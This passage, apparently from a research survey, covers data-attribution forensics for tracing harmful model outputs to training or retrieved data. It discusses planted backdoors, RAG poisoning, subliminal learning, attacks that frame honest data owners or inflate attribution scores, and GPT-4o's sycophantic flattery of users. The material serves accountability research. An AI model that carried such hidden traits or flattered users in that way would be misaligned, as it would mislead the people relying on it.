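Nearly all of those documents come from pretraining, where the responsible party may be a website, someone who edited one of its pages, or a vendor who collected the pages. Post-training used only 1.7 million documents. These might come from a labelling firm, another language model or the developer's own staff, and the developer is more likely to know which.

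### Searching for the same words

The most direct approach is to search the training data for phrases from the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that does this for the whole OLMo corpus. Its index sorts every position in the corpus by the text that follows, much as a dictionary sorts words. A search can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes only about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries.

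For each position in a model's answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of tokens that also appears word for word in the training data. It keeps the runs least likely to occur by chance, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and retrieves up to ten documents for each. It then ranks the documents with BM25, a standard search formula that scores documents higher for shared words, especially rare ones. In a test on 98 conversations, the search averaged 4.5 seconds per answer. A language model rated the relevance of the top document at 1.82 out of 3 on average.

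Liu and colleagues caution that a match doesn't show that the document caused the answer. A phrase such as "take two tablets every four hours" could match many legitimate leaflets. A planted document that gave the same advice in other words might not appear. The user can open the original web page for most pretraining documents, which identifies the website but not necessarily the author.

Small changes in wording can also hide the source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on code with renamed variables and functions. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace's mean reciprocal rank was 30 to 45 percentage points lower than a competing tool's, because each new name interrupted the match.

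### How reliable are influence functions?

Influence functions estimate how a training example affected the model, so they don't need the example and the output to share words. Sindlinger and colleagues credit Grosse and colleagues with first applying them to large language models, in 2023. Grosse's team examined the examples with the highest influence scores and concluded that the scores depended more on surface features of the text than on its meaning.

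*Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2024) introduced TrackStar, which searched more than 160 billion tokens for examples that had influenced a model with 8 billion parameters. TrackStar was the best method for finding influential examples, but BM25 was better at finding passages that stated the relevant fact. *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) found that influence functions performed relatively poorly on several tasks and suggested that earlier successes came more from the choice of case studies than from accurate calculation.

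In a more controlled test, Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model on a full dataset and another on the same data with every sentence they could find that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact removed. They then selected questions that only the first model got right and checked whether the influence scores traced those answers to the removed sentences.

The results depended heavily on what the model had learned. For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the ten highest-scoring examples contained the pattern. For reflexives such as "himself", the best result was 30%, although BM25 found them perfectly. For facts, the best result was 35% on a mixed corpus and 26% on Wikipedia.

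Many of the other examples were related to the answer. When a question was about a fact linking two names, such as Paris and France, 66% of the top ten Wikipedia sentences mentioned only one of them, and 19% mentioned both. These sentences may have influenced the model, because of the roughly 660 Wikipedia-supported facts it had learned, the model trained without the supporting sentences still got about 400 right. A hospital could therefore rank highly because its documents often mention the medicine, even if none of them gives the wrong dose.

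Sindlinger and colleagues warn that mistaken scores could lead to unwarranted blame. Their models were small and trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens, and they trained each only once, so the percentages may differ for commercial models. Checking the scores by retraining takes a lot of computation even in research. The experiments in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) required about 5,700 hours on graphics processors for this step.

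A dishonest party might also try several methods and report only the one that supports its claim, as *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) points out. The hospitals could guard against this by agreeing on a method before an investigation starts.

### Recovering planted examples

Real training data has no record of which examples caused which behaviour, so researchers plant examples and test whether a tracing method can find them. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* did this with harmful answers, backdoors and false facts.

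Gao and colleagues tested CodeTracer on eight attacks with three kinds of insecure code. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the planted files, while Shan and colleagues' clustering method missed 17% to 89%. When Gao and colleagues removed the files CodeTracer had flagged, the attacks succeeded at most 3% of the time, so the flagged files evidently included most of what made the attacks work.

However, CodeTracer also flagged between 25 and 72 clean files, so in every attack with the usual 20 planted files, most of the flagged files were clean. Seventy-two files are only 0.09% of the 80,000 clean files, but they could belong to 72 different programmers. A trace took about 47 seconds and cost $0.33, so there would probably be time for a person to review the list before anyone contacted a programmer.

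CodeTracer works because the planted files contain the same kind of insecure code as the completion. In *emergent misalignment*, the harmful output does not resemble the training data in this way. A model fine-tuned to write insecure code also starts giving harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, tested whether gradients could connect harmful answers to the training data behind them. They compared the gradients of harmful answers from two models with those of 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples. In a random pair of one insecure and one secure example, the insecure one scored higher 86.5% of the time for a Mistral model, but only 60.4% of the time for a Qwen model, where guessing would give 50%. The gradients therefore contain some evidence of the connection, but the Qwen result is much too weak to justify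 accusing anyone.

The method is fast enough for large datasets. It calculates gradients only for the last four blocks of the network and stores 64 numbers per layer. On eight graphics processors, it processed all 939,343 examples in Tulu 3, a public post-training dataset, in about an hour. Reddy and colleagues then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers. For one model, this reduced the success rate of an attack on its safety training from 47.7% to 37%. When they instead removed the 20% whose content a language model judged least safe, the rate fell only to 47.3%.

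That 20% is about 188,000 examples, which is reasonable for a filter but far too many for a list of suspects. Reddy and colleagues suggest using the method for forensics but haven't tested it on a planted attack.

### Traits that the data never mentions

In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a trait to another model through data that doesn't mention the trait, which they called *subliminal learning*. *Nature* published the work in 2026. In the experiment, as *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises it, the researchers told a "teacher" model that it was obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A "student" model trained only on these lists sometimes showed a fondness for cats as well.

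Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also in a Qwen model. But it may not be general. The evidence is mixed when the teacher and student are different models, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters.

An auditor who searched the lists for the word "cat" would find nothing, and reading them or asking a language model to judge them probably wouldn't help. OLMoTrace and CodeTracer would probably fail too, since both look for training data that resembles the output. Ordinary text can have the same effect as numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a preference for dolphins passed through faithful paraphrases of unrelated text, and even of text that contradicted the preference. In both cases, the preference became about 18 or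 19 percentage points more common.

Gradient methods could in principle find the responsible data, because they don't depend on its meaning. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?*, Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues (2026) tested three such methods on models with 1, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They ranked the lists of numbers by score, divided the ranking into ten equal parts and trained a separate student on each part. If the scores were accurate, students trained on higher-ranked lists would show the preference more often.

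With the best method, a type of influence function called EK-FAC, this worked well for a preference for dogs in the 3-billion-parameter model, but less well for elephants. In the 7-billion-parameter model, scoring whole lists worked only for dogs. Scoring individual tokens was more reliable, probably because only a small share of the tokens transmit the preference. The strongest method overall compared the teacher's choices with those of teachers that preferred other animals. An investigator who didn't know what the attacker wanted to teach the model would struggle to make that comparison.

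A record of where the data came from may be more useful here than the data itself. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* suggests tracking the origin of generated data and testing the model that produced it. For example, if one hospital had bought artificial patient records from a vendor, the auditor could ask which model wrote them and check whether that model gave the same dangerous advice.

### Texts retrieved at answer time

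The wrong dose might come from a text the system looked up rather than from the training data. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), the system searches a database for texts related to the question and adds the best matches to the model's input. An attacker can change the answer by planting a text in that database.

*Traceback of Poisoning Attacks to Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes RAGForensics, a method that starts from the user's question and the wrong answer. It retrieves the K texts most relevant to the question, where K is the number the system normally uses, and asks a language model whether each one led to that answer. It removes any text the model flags and searches again, since other planted texts may have ranked just below the first K. It stops when it has found K texts that the model does not flag.

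Tracing a harmful output to a retrieved text is easier than tracing it to training data because the model reads only a few texts before it answers, and the operator can keep a list of them. The operator can also delete a suspicious text and ask the question again in seconds, whereas properly removing a training document means retraining the model. A planted text is also harder to hide because the system won't retrieve it unless it resembles the question, while poisoned training data doesn't have to resemble anything in the output.

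RAGForensics can still fail if the model learned the false information during training, because then no retrieved text is responsible. Zhang and colleagues therefore also try to distinguish ordinary mistakes from poisoning. But a leaflet with an accidentally misprinted dose could still look like a planted text. The method returns a list of texts, so the operator also needs records of who added them to the database.

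*Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) presents a related tool, RAGOrigin, which narrows the search to a few dozen texts and gives each a responsibility score. When Gao and colleagues applied RAGForensics and RAGOrigin to planted training files, both tools usually missed more than half of the files.

### Naming a source

All the methods so far find texts that resemble the output or may have influenced it, but none of the experiments tested whether an investigator could then identify who supplied those texts. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) come closer to this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, although nobody had planted the behaviour they traced. They studied a 7-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2 that refused harmful requests but complied about 7.6% of the time when the user added a harmless instruction, such as "no more than 50 words".

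The behaviour came from *preference training*, in which the developer trains the model to favour the accepted answer in each pair over the rejected one. Twenty other language models had written the answers, and GPT-4o had graded them. Xiao and Aranguri measured how the model's internal activations differed between refusing and complying, then looked for pairs in which the accepted and rejected answers differed in a similar way. They checked the result by changing the data and retraining the model.

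| Change to the 378,341 training pairs | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 7.6% |
| Remove 30,000 random pairs | 6.7% |
| Remove the 30,000 highest-ranked pairs | 2.9% |
| Swap accepted and rejected in those pairs | 1.7% |
| Remove four source models chosen by the same ranking | 2.3% |
| Remove four source models chosen by a variant of the ranking | 1.2% |

To choose the four source models, Xiao and Aranguri calculated what percentage of each model's accepted answers appeared among the 3,000 highest-ranked pairs. Removing everything from those models reduced the behaviour by up to 85%, which is good evidence that their answers contributed to it. To establish that these four were especially responsible, an auditor would also want to know the effect of removing four others.

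Swapping the labels worked better than deleting the pairs, even though it kept every answer in the training set and changed only which one the model was trained to prefer. This makes it harder to assign blame. The source models had written the harmful answers, but GPT-4o had rated them above refusals, using a grading system that the developer had chosen. Investigators who named only the source models would overlook both the grader and the developer.

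When people grade a model's outputs for training, the party responsible for a harmful output may be a labelling firm. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) reports that influence functions can detect labellers' biases in preference data. This could help an operator decide which labellers' work to review, but bias isn't evidence of intent to harm.

Watermarks can identify a dataset more directly if its owner adds them before training. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) used a different secret key to watermark each dataset, then fine-tuned a model on a medical dataset and a mathematics dataset and tested for each watermark. Tests with the correct keys detected the watermarks, and the probability of such strong results arising by chance was below 10⁻⁴⁴. Tests with the wrong keys found no sign of a watermark.

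A positive watermark test proves that the developer used a dataset, but not that the dataset caused a particular answer. For example, if ten hospitals watermarked their data and one of them supplied a wrong dose, all ten tests should be positive, whichever hospital supplied it.

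## How honest data owners come to be accused

An operator who treated a positive watermark test as an accusation would blame nine honest hospitals along with the one that supplied the wrong dose. Cryptographers have a formal definition of accountability that rules this out. Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt proposed it in *Accountability* (2010) for protocols that rely on partly trusted parties, such as notaries. A judge examines the evidence from one run of the protocol and may issue a verdict. The judge must never blame a party that followed the protocol (*fairness*) and must blame someone whenever the protocol fails to achieve its goal (*completeness*). A judge could easily meet the first requirement alone by never blaming anyone, or the second alone by always blaming everyone.

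Meeting both is difficult even for cryptographic protocols. When Kuesters and colleagues applied the definition to contract signing, voting and auctions, they found unexpected weaknesses, and one protocol was unusable in practice until they repaired it.

Traceback scores meet neither demand. In the Arc example, an altered dataset has less than a one in 10⁶⁷ chance of passing the check, while Rose and colleagues aim for a false accusation rate of one in 1,000 honest owners. And when no score exceeds the threshold, the auditor blames nobody, even if the event was a real attack.

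Mishra, Abidin and Preneel (2026), in *VeilFL*, come much closer to the formal standard in federated learning, but only by narrowing what counts as a fault. A data owner commits a fault by submitting two different updates in one round, or by sending an update x that breaks a published size limit B:

x₁² + x₂² + … + x_d² ≤ B

Mishra and colleagues prove that an honest owner who submits at most once per round has at most a negligible chance of being assigned a fault it didn't cause. The proof assumes that the two servers checking the updates follow the protocol and don't collude. The public log can't repeat the private size check and relies on both servers' signatures instead, so two colluding servers could frame an honest owner.

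The proof is possible because the rule is exact and everyone knows it in advance. No comparable rule separates a poisoned scan from an honest one, especially when the label is correct. A harmful update that stays within the size limit isn't a fault, and Mishra and colleagues leave such updates out of scope.

### Honest data that resemble the error

Honest data owners are probably most often accused when an operator traces a mistake that no attacker caused. A model that labels 97% of scans correctly mislabels 300 in 10,000, and an operator who traced all 300 would mostly be tracing ordinary mistakes. Shan and colleagues offer a test for ordinary mistakes but leave a comprehensive study of them out of scope. Jia and colleagues also offer a test, but their main results assume that somebody has already confirmed the attack.

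Hospitals with unusual data are more likely to be wrongly accused. Suppose the third hospital is the only one that treats patients with a certain metal implant, and nearly all of those patients had benign growths. The model learns to associate the implant with "benign". A clinic then sends the scan of a patient with the implant and a malignant tumour, and the model returns "benign". The third hospital's scans may well get the highest scores. They did contribute to the mistake, but they are all genuine and correctly labelled.

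Rose and colleagues assume that honest examples don't align closely enough with an attack to make the wrong label more likely, so planted examples must align more closely than honest ones. The assumption is plausible for a backdoor whose trigger appears in no honest scan, but less plausible for the implant. Their experiments didn't include an honest owner whose data was this unusual.

FLForensics also scores each owner on a second input, random noise, to clear honest owners who have many examples of the wrong label. This wouldn't help the third hospital. Random noise contains no implant, so the hospital might score high on the clinic's scan and low on the noise, just as an attacker would. The auditor could use another implant patient's scan instead of noise, but that might also clear an attacker who had chosen the implant as a trigger.

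The problem also arises outside federated learning. Jia and colleagues report that GAS and Shan and colleagues' clustering both become less accurate on unbalanced training data, even when the auditor can read all of it.

### Framing another owner

An attacker who wants another hospital to be blamed could plant scans that resemble that hospital's, from the same type of machine and similar patients, since the attacker normally can't change the hospital's own data. An auditor with reliable records would still find the planted scans under the attacker's name. But the other hospital's genuine scans might fall into the same cluster or receive similar scores, so the auditor could accuse both.

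How well this works depends partly on what the attacker knows. Rose and colleagues assume that the attacker fully knows the tracing method but knows only the datasets it controls. Such an attacker would have to guess what the honest hospital's scans look like. The attackers in Shan and colleagues' evasion tests wouldn't have had to guess, but none of them tried to frame anyone.

Rose and colleagues' combined attack on unlearning comes closer to framing honest owners, because it left the ranking of owners barely better than random. An operator who acted on that ranking would usually have started with an innocent hospital. But only 0.02% of honest owners exceeded the threshold, and an operator who accused only owners above it would almost never have accused anyone, guilty or innocent.

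A dishonest clinic that uses the service can try to frame a hospital without planting anything. If one ordinary mistake in 1,000 gives a particular hospital a score above the threshold, the clinic could keep reporting genuine mistakes until one incriminates that hospital. Rose and colleagues exclude this by assumption, and commitments wouldn't prevent it, because the predictions are genuine. The operator could limit the number of reports from each clinic and record the reports that led to no accusation.

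Privacy measures can also cause honest data owners to be accused. *Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning* (2022) describes a scheme in which data owners exchange fragments of their model updates before sending them to the server. A malicious owner could give a poisoned fragment to an honest one, who would then submit it as part of a mixed update. The paper's analysis includes attackers who do this to discredit honest owners. With 20 attackers among 100 owners, poison could reach at most 40 of the mixed updates. The proposed protection is a reputation system that leads honest owners to refuse further exchanges with the attackers. But if the server stored the mixed updates for a later traceback, some of the poison would still be recorded under honest owners' names.

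### Honest owners who supplied the poison

A traceback can correctly identify the hospital that supplied the planted scans and still lead to a false accusation, if the hospital didn't know they were planted. Published error rates don't count this as a mistake. Jia and colleagues, like Rose and colleagues, classify a data owner compromised by an attacker as malicious, so accusing a hacked hospital raises the true positive rate.

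The table shows how the three main threat models treat each route.

| Route to a false accusation | Shan and colleagues | Rose and colleagues | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mistake | Mostly out of scope, with a separate test | Included; the threshold limits accusations | Excluded from the main setting, with a separate test |
| Unusual honest data | No specific assumption | Assumes honest data align less closely than poison | Covers owners with many examples of the wrong label |
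| Imitation of another owner | Possible, but the tests cover only hiding | Possible, without knowledge of honest owners' data | Possible |
| Event chosen to incriminate | Assumes a poisoning event | Excluded | Assumes a confirmed attack |
| Hacked owner | Traces the data, not the owner's guilt | Counts as malicious | Counts as malicious |

### How many of the accused are guilty

Even a very low false positive rate can produce more false accusations than correct ones if most events are ordinary mistakes. Suppose the operator traces 1,000 events from the model trained by the ten hospitals. Ten were caused by one of the hospitals poisoning its data, and the other 990 are ordinary mistakes. Suppose also that the false positive rate is 0.1% per honest hospital and the true positive rate is 50%, about what UTrace achieved against a single Witches' Brew attacker.

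All ten hospitals are innocent of each of the 990 ordinary mistakes, and nine are innocent of each of the 10 poisonings. That makes 990 × 10 + 10 × 9, or 9,990, opportunities for a false accusation. The auditor makes about ten false accusations and five correct ones, so only about a third of the accusations are correct.

In general, the share of correct accusations is

mT / (mT + F[(N − m)n + m(n − 1)])

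where N is the number of events, m the number that are poisoning by a single owner, n the number of owners, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate.

Screening out ordinary mistakes before tracing can greatly reduce false accusations. Jia and colleagues tried a test that correctly identified 48 of 50 attacks and 49 of 50 ordinary mistakes. A screen with the same accuracy would let through about 20 of the 990 ordinary mistakes and wrongly remove an average of 0.4 of the ten attacks. The auditor would then make 4.8 correct accusations and about 0.3 false ones, so 94% would be correct. The table repeats the calculation for different numbers of poisoning events.

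| Poisoning events in 1,000 | Correct accusations, no screen | False accusations, no screen | Share correct, no screen | Share correct, with screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 5% | 70% |
| 10 | 5 | 10.0 | 33% | 94% |
| 100 | 50 | 9.9 | 83% | 98% |

The last column assumes that ordinary mistakes that pass the screen are no more likely than others to incriminate someone. That may be far too optimistic. The implant patient's scan gives the third hospital a high score because the mistake depends on one group of scans, and it might pass the screen for the same reason. In the worst case, every mistake that leads to a false accusation passes. With ten poisoning events, the operator would then still make about ten false accusations, and still only about a third of all accusations would be correct.

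An honest hospital with a 0.1% chance of being falsely accused per event would have a 63% chance (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of at least one accusation over the 1,000 events, if the events are independent. Individual hospitals' rates may also differ widely from the average. If all ten false accusations fell on the third hospital, its rate would be about 1%, and the operator might take ten separate accusations as overwhelming evidence of guilt.

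If an attacker had broken into one hospital's archive and planted the data behind all ten poisonings there, all five "correct" accusations would name that hospital, and everyone accused would be innocent.

### Attacks on attribution scores

Research on paying for data gives some idea of how easily a participant can manipulate scores like these. *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who repeatedly buys training data and, for each test example, pays a fixed amount for each of the k most influential training examples. A dishonest provider makes small changes to real data to win more of those payments, without access to the developer's training set or the model's internals.

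Wang and colleagues tested two attacks on image classification and text generation. In one, the provider knew what kind of data the developer used and how it trained the model, and raised its share of the payments to between 200% and 456% of the original. In the other, the provider could only send inputs to an earlier model and observe its predictions, and raised its share to between 185% and 643% of the original. These figures follow the paper's introduction, but the abstract describes some of them as increases *by* that amount, which would make the effect larger.

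The second attack worked because many attribution methods give high scores to outliers, examples unlike the rest of the data. Statisticians used influence functions to find outliers long before anyone applied them to neural networks. An honest hospital with rare cases could be accused because its data also gets high scores.

*On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* tested manipulation in federated learning with ten data owners, one of them dishonest. The server scored each owner with a version of the Shapley value based on how much its updates improved the model. The dishonest owner started in last place and finished between second and seventh across nine combinations of dataset and model. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, its share of the total score rose from 5.5% to 16.8%. A similar attack worked against leave-one-out scores in the one combination reported.

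The attack was meant to preserve the model's accuracy, but accuracy fell by up to 4.4 percentage points in six of the nine combinations and rose in the other three. A standard filter for unusual updates removed the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, while removing one owner at random would have caught the attacker in 10%.

The shares add up to 100%, so one owner's gain must come from the others. But the honest owners didn't all lose in proportion, and some kept their share or gained slightly. An honest owner's score can therefore change because of what somebody else submitted.

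These experiments are only indirect evidence about blame. The attackers wanted credit for improving the model, whereas a poisoner would want a low responsibility score and perhaps a high one for someone else. *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated* (2024) is closer to framing in one respect, because its targeted attacks change the influence scores of particular training examples. Someone who could do the same to a traceback score could target another hospital's examples.

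### Safeguards for the accused

Requiring evidence from several events could greatly reduce false accusations. Suppose the operator has three events that seem to come from the same attack and accuses a hospital only if it exceeds the threshold in at least two. If the events are independent, an honest hospital's risk of being accused falls from one in 1,000 to about three in a million. A malicious hospital with a 50% chance of being caught in each event still has a 50% chance of being caught under this rule. But three events involving the same implant would hardly be independent, and the third hospital might exceed the threshold in all of them. Rose and colleagues traced one event at a time, so their error rates don't measure how much a rule like this would help.

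The operator could also require two different methods to agree. If each had a 0.1% false positive rate and their mistakes were independent, both would flag the same honest hospital one time in a million, but the true positive rate would fall from 50% to 25%. Requiring agreement is most useful when one method has a weakness that the other doesn't share. In the BadNets tests with one attacker, for example, requiring UTrace to agree with unlearning would have blocked nearly all of unlearning's false accusations. This wouldn't protect the third hospital, since its scans really did contribute to the error and any accurate method should find this. The operator would need other evidence, such as a radiologist's review of the scans or the hospital's access logs.

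Retraining without the suspected data has more experimental support. Hammoudeh and Lowd used it, as did Xiao and Aranguri, but both teams were testing what had caused a behaviour, not whether a supplier was guilty. Removing the third hospital's scans might well correct the implant error, and an operator could mistake this for confirmation of an attack. If the error persisted, that wouldn't clear the hospital either, because it might have accomplices.

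A useful retraining test would also need a comparison. The operator could train five models on all the data, five without the accused hospital's data, and five without the data of an honest hospital of similar size. If the error disappeared only in the models trained without the accused hospital's data, chance would be a less likely explanation. Secure training on CIFAR-10 took 15 hours per model in the Arc experiments. At that rate, the 15 runs would take more than nine days.

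An accused hospital should also be able to contest the result. It would need to know the event, its score, the threshold and the method, and ideally which of its scans scored highest. With that list, the third hospital could point out that the scans all show the same implant. Rose and colleagues keep scores for individual scans secret to protect patients, but the servers could reveal each scan's score only to the hospital that supplied it. A guilty hospital would still learn which of its planted scans the auditor had noticed, and any hospital that passed the list on might disclose something about the clinic's patient.

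Only service users can request an audit in Arc, so the hospitals would have to agree on a separate way to start an appeal. Neither Rose and colleagues nor Shan and colleagues measured how often an appeal would correct a false accusation.

The consequences can also depend on the strength of the evidence. VeilFL takes this approach with anonymous data owners, because Mishra and colleagues consider it too harsh to reveal an owner's identity after one oversized update, which may be accidental. After a confirmed fault, one committee reveals a code that links the fault to others by the same owner. A second committee can help to identify the owner only once the log contains a set number of linked faults. Mishra and colleagues prove that a group of dishonest committee members below a certain size can't bypass these stages. The extra stage adds little time, since each stage took at most 4.3 milliseconds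 in their tests.

The tests don't show how many faults to require. Under a similar rule for traceback, an honest hospital in the 1,000-event example would have an 8% chance of at least three accusations, compared with 63% for at least one, again assuming independence. The required number should also depend on how long the system has been running. In VeilFL, an owner's fault count carries over when it renews its credential and resets only under a new policy, so an honest owner who occasionally exceeds the size limit could eventually reach any fixed number.

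Waiting for repeated accusations also favours an attacker who needs only one error. The operator could respond to a first accusation with easily reversed steps, such as preserving the hospital's records, having someone review the highest-scoring scans and leaving those scans out of the next training run. These steps would limit further harm from a guilty hospital and do relatively little harm to an innocent one, provided the operator kept the accusation confidential.

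## Cases from deployed systems and what the law asks for

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and on 28 April it began to withdraw the update because it had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes a model that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Willison (2025), in a blog post with the same title, compared OpenAI's account to a good report on a service outage.

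OpenAI traced the fault to how it had rewarded the model. In post-training, a *reward signal* is a score for how good an answer is, and the training program adjusts the model to earn higher scores. The update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes OpenAI's conclusion that the changes "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had kept the flattery in check.

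Restoring the earlier version works like a leave-one-out test on the whole update. If the flattery disappears, something in the update caused it, but the developer still doesn't know which part. To test whether the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were responsible, OpenAI could retrain the model without them and keep everything else the same. People outside the company don't have the training data to run this test, so they have to take much of OpenAI's explanation on trust.

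GPT‑4o could have become sycophantic without anyone planting bad data. OpenAI's first account of the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, mentions 500 million weekly users. If millions of honest ratings each pushed the model slightly towards flattery, every user's responsibility score would be close to zero, and an auditor would be right to accuse none of them. OpenAI chose to train on the ratings and decided how to combine them with other signals. According to Futurism, the company also ignored expert testers who had commented on the model's behaviour. So although the ratings may have contributed to the problem, OpenAI is mainly to blame.

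### The ByteDance lawsuit

In November 2024, Chinese media reported that ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, was suing a former intern for 8 million yuan, about $1.1 million. According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company alleges that the intern tampered with the code of an internal model-training project in June and July 2024 because they were dissatisfied with how the company allocated resources. ByteDance dismissed the intern in August and also wants a public apology.

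Chen's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1 million damages* reports that a Beijing court has accepted the case, but this doesn't mean that the court accepts the allegations. ByteDance declined to comment, according to Insurance Journal's *China’s ByteDance Seeks $1.1M in Damages From Ex-Intern in AI Breach Case* (2024). Descriptions of the sabotage differ. The Star's *ByteDance seeks US$1.1mil damages from intern in AI breach case, report says* (2024) describes the alleged target as the infrastructure for training ByteDance's large language model. In TechNode's report, ByteDance claims that the intern interfered with a research project but didn't affect any official projects.

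If the allegation is true, a search of the training data might have found nothing, because the sabotage was in the code. The access logs and the code's change history would be the obvious places to look. They can show which account made a change, though someone else may have used that account. The reported allegations also don't involve a wrong output from a deployed model, so a traceback would have had no misclassification to start from.

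### How this evidence compares with responsibility scores

| Evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Access logs and change records | Which account changed a file, and when | Who used the account, and whether the change affected the model |
| Comparing two versions of a model | That something in an update caused the fault | Which part of the update |
| Matching text | That the training data contained the same words | Whether the model learned its answer from them |
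| Responsibility scores | Whose data probably pushed the model towards the error | Whether anyone planted that data |

OpenAI's explanation and the reported allegations against the intern don't rely on responsibility scores. None of the tracing studies discussed so far reports an operator using such a score to name a data owner in a real dispute. Xiao and Aranguri came closest, but their work was a research project and involved no dispute.

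Both companies also had an easier problem than the ten hospitals, because each controlled its own training and could look for what had changed at a particular time. When ten hospitals contribute to a model's first training run, there is no earlier version to compare it with, and the delivery records show only that all ten supplied scans. Responsibility scores would be more useful there because they can distinguish between data owners who contributed at the same time.

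### Duties under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act places many duties on *providers*, the firms that develop AI systems or put them on the market under their own name. In the hospital example, the operator would probably be the provider. The duties most relevant to tracing apply to *high-risk* systems, and the EU has postponed most of those duties. The amending law, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026).

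The postponed duties now start on 2 December 2027 for listed sensitive uses, including employment and access to essential services. They start on 2 August 2028 for AI in products with their own EU safety laws. The later date would probably apply to the lung-scan classifier, because medical devices are among those products. A system already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can limit some duties if a product's own safety law gives at least equal protection.

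Article 12 (reproduced in Springlex's *Article 12 Record-keeping*) requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. They could also help an auditor reproduce the error that missed the tumour, if the operator still has them when the error is discovered. But Article 12 doesn't require checkpoints or gradients, so an operator could comply and still have no training record from which to trace the error.

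Article 15 deals with poisoning directly. As worded in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 15*, it requires providers to take measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data. The non-binding summary in the European Commission's *Article 15* mentions only prevention. Traceback is one possible response to an attack, though a provider could argue that retraining on fresh data is enough. Article 15 also uses "model poisoning" for attacks on pre-trained components, whereas NIST uses the term for malicious updates in federated learning. A hospital that sent such an update wouldn't clearly fall under either of the Article's poisoning terms, but the general duty of cybersecurity would probably still apply.

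Article 25 requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and anyone who supplies it with AI models, tools, services, components or processes. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Since the Omnibus, breaching this duty can lead to a fine. A labelling firm supplies a service, so it would probably need such an agreement. It is less clear whether a hospital that supplies only scans would need one, because the list doesn't mention data. Even where Article 25 applies, its purpose is compliance with the Act, so hospitals that want a right to trace errors should write one into their contract.

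Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, including those a system caused indirectly. Sources disagree about when this duty starts. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, gives the same two later dates as for the other duties. The disagreement may arise because the Omnibus postponed the rules that define a high-risk system but didn't name Article 73 among the postponed provisions. A provider can hardly report an incident with a high-risk system before the definition applies, so in practice the duty probably starts on the later dates.

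A report under Article 73 doesn't require a finished traceback. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) announced draft guidance on these reports, and Latvijas Banka notes that the draft explains how to assess whether an AI system caused an incident. For the missed tumour, that means linking the label "benign" to the harm to the patient, which the operator could do without knowing which hospital's scans had led to the label.

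The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, such as a company's own chatbot. Under the Omnibus, it can order a firm to retain all the data and documents needed to check compliance with the Act, which might preserve a training record that the firm would otherwise delete. But the AI Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so an injured person probably couldn't rely on it to supply evidence for a lawsuit.

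### Who pays under the Product Liability Directive

The AI Act's duties don't determine who compensates the patient. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), the Product Liability Directive, covers harm from defective products, including software. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, and the older directive still covers earlier ones. It compensates people for injuries and for damage to private property or data, so a clinic couldn't use it to recover lost income.

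The patient with the missed tumour wouldn't need to trace the error to particular training data to win a claim. The manufacturer, here probably the operator, is liable for a defective product even if it did nothing wrong. Its liability isn't reduced even if a third party, such as a poisoner, helped cause the damage.

The patient has to prove that the classifier was defective, that there was damage, and that the defect caused it. Once the patient has shown that the claim is plausible, a court can order the operator to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order has to be proportionate, and the court must consider the interests of others, which here would include the hospitals and their patients. The court presumes that the product was defective if the operator doesn't disclose the evidence, or if the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. Once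 Article 15 of the AI Act applies, a failure to take measures against poisoning might count as such a breach.

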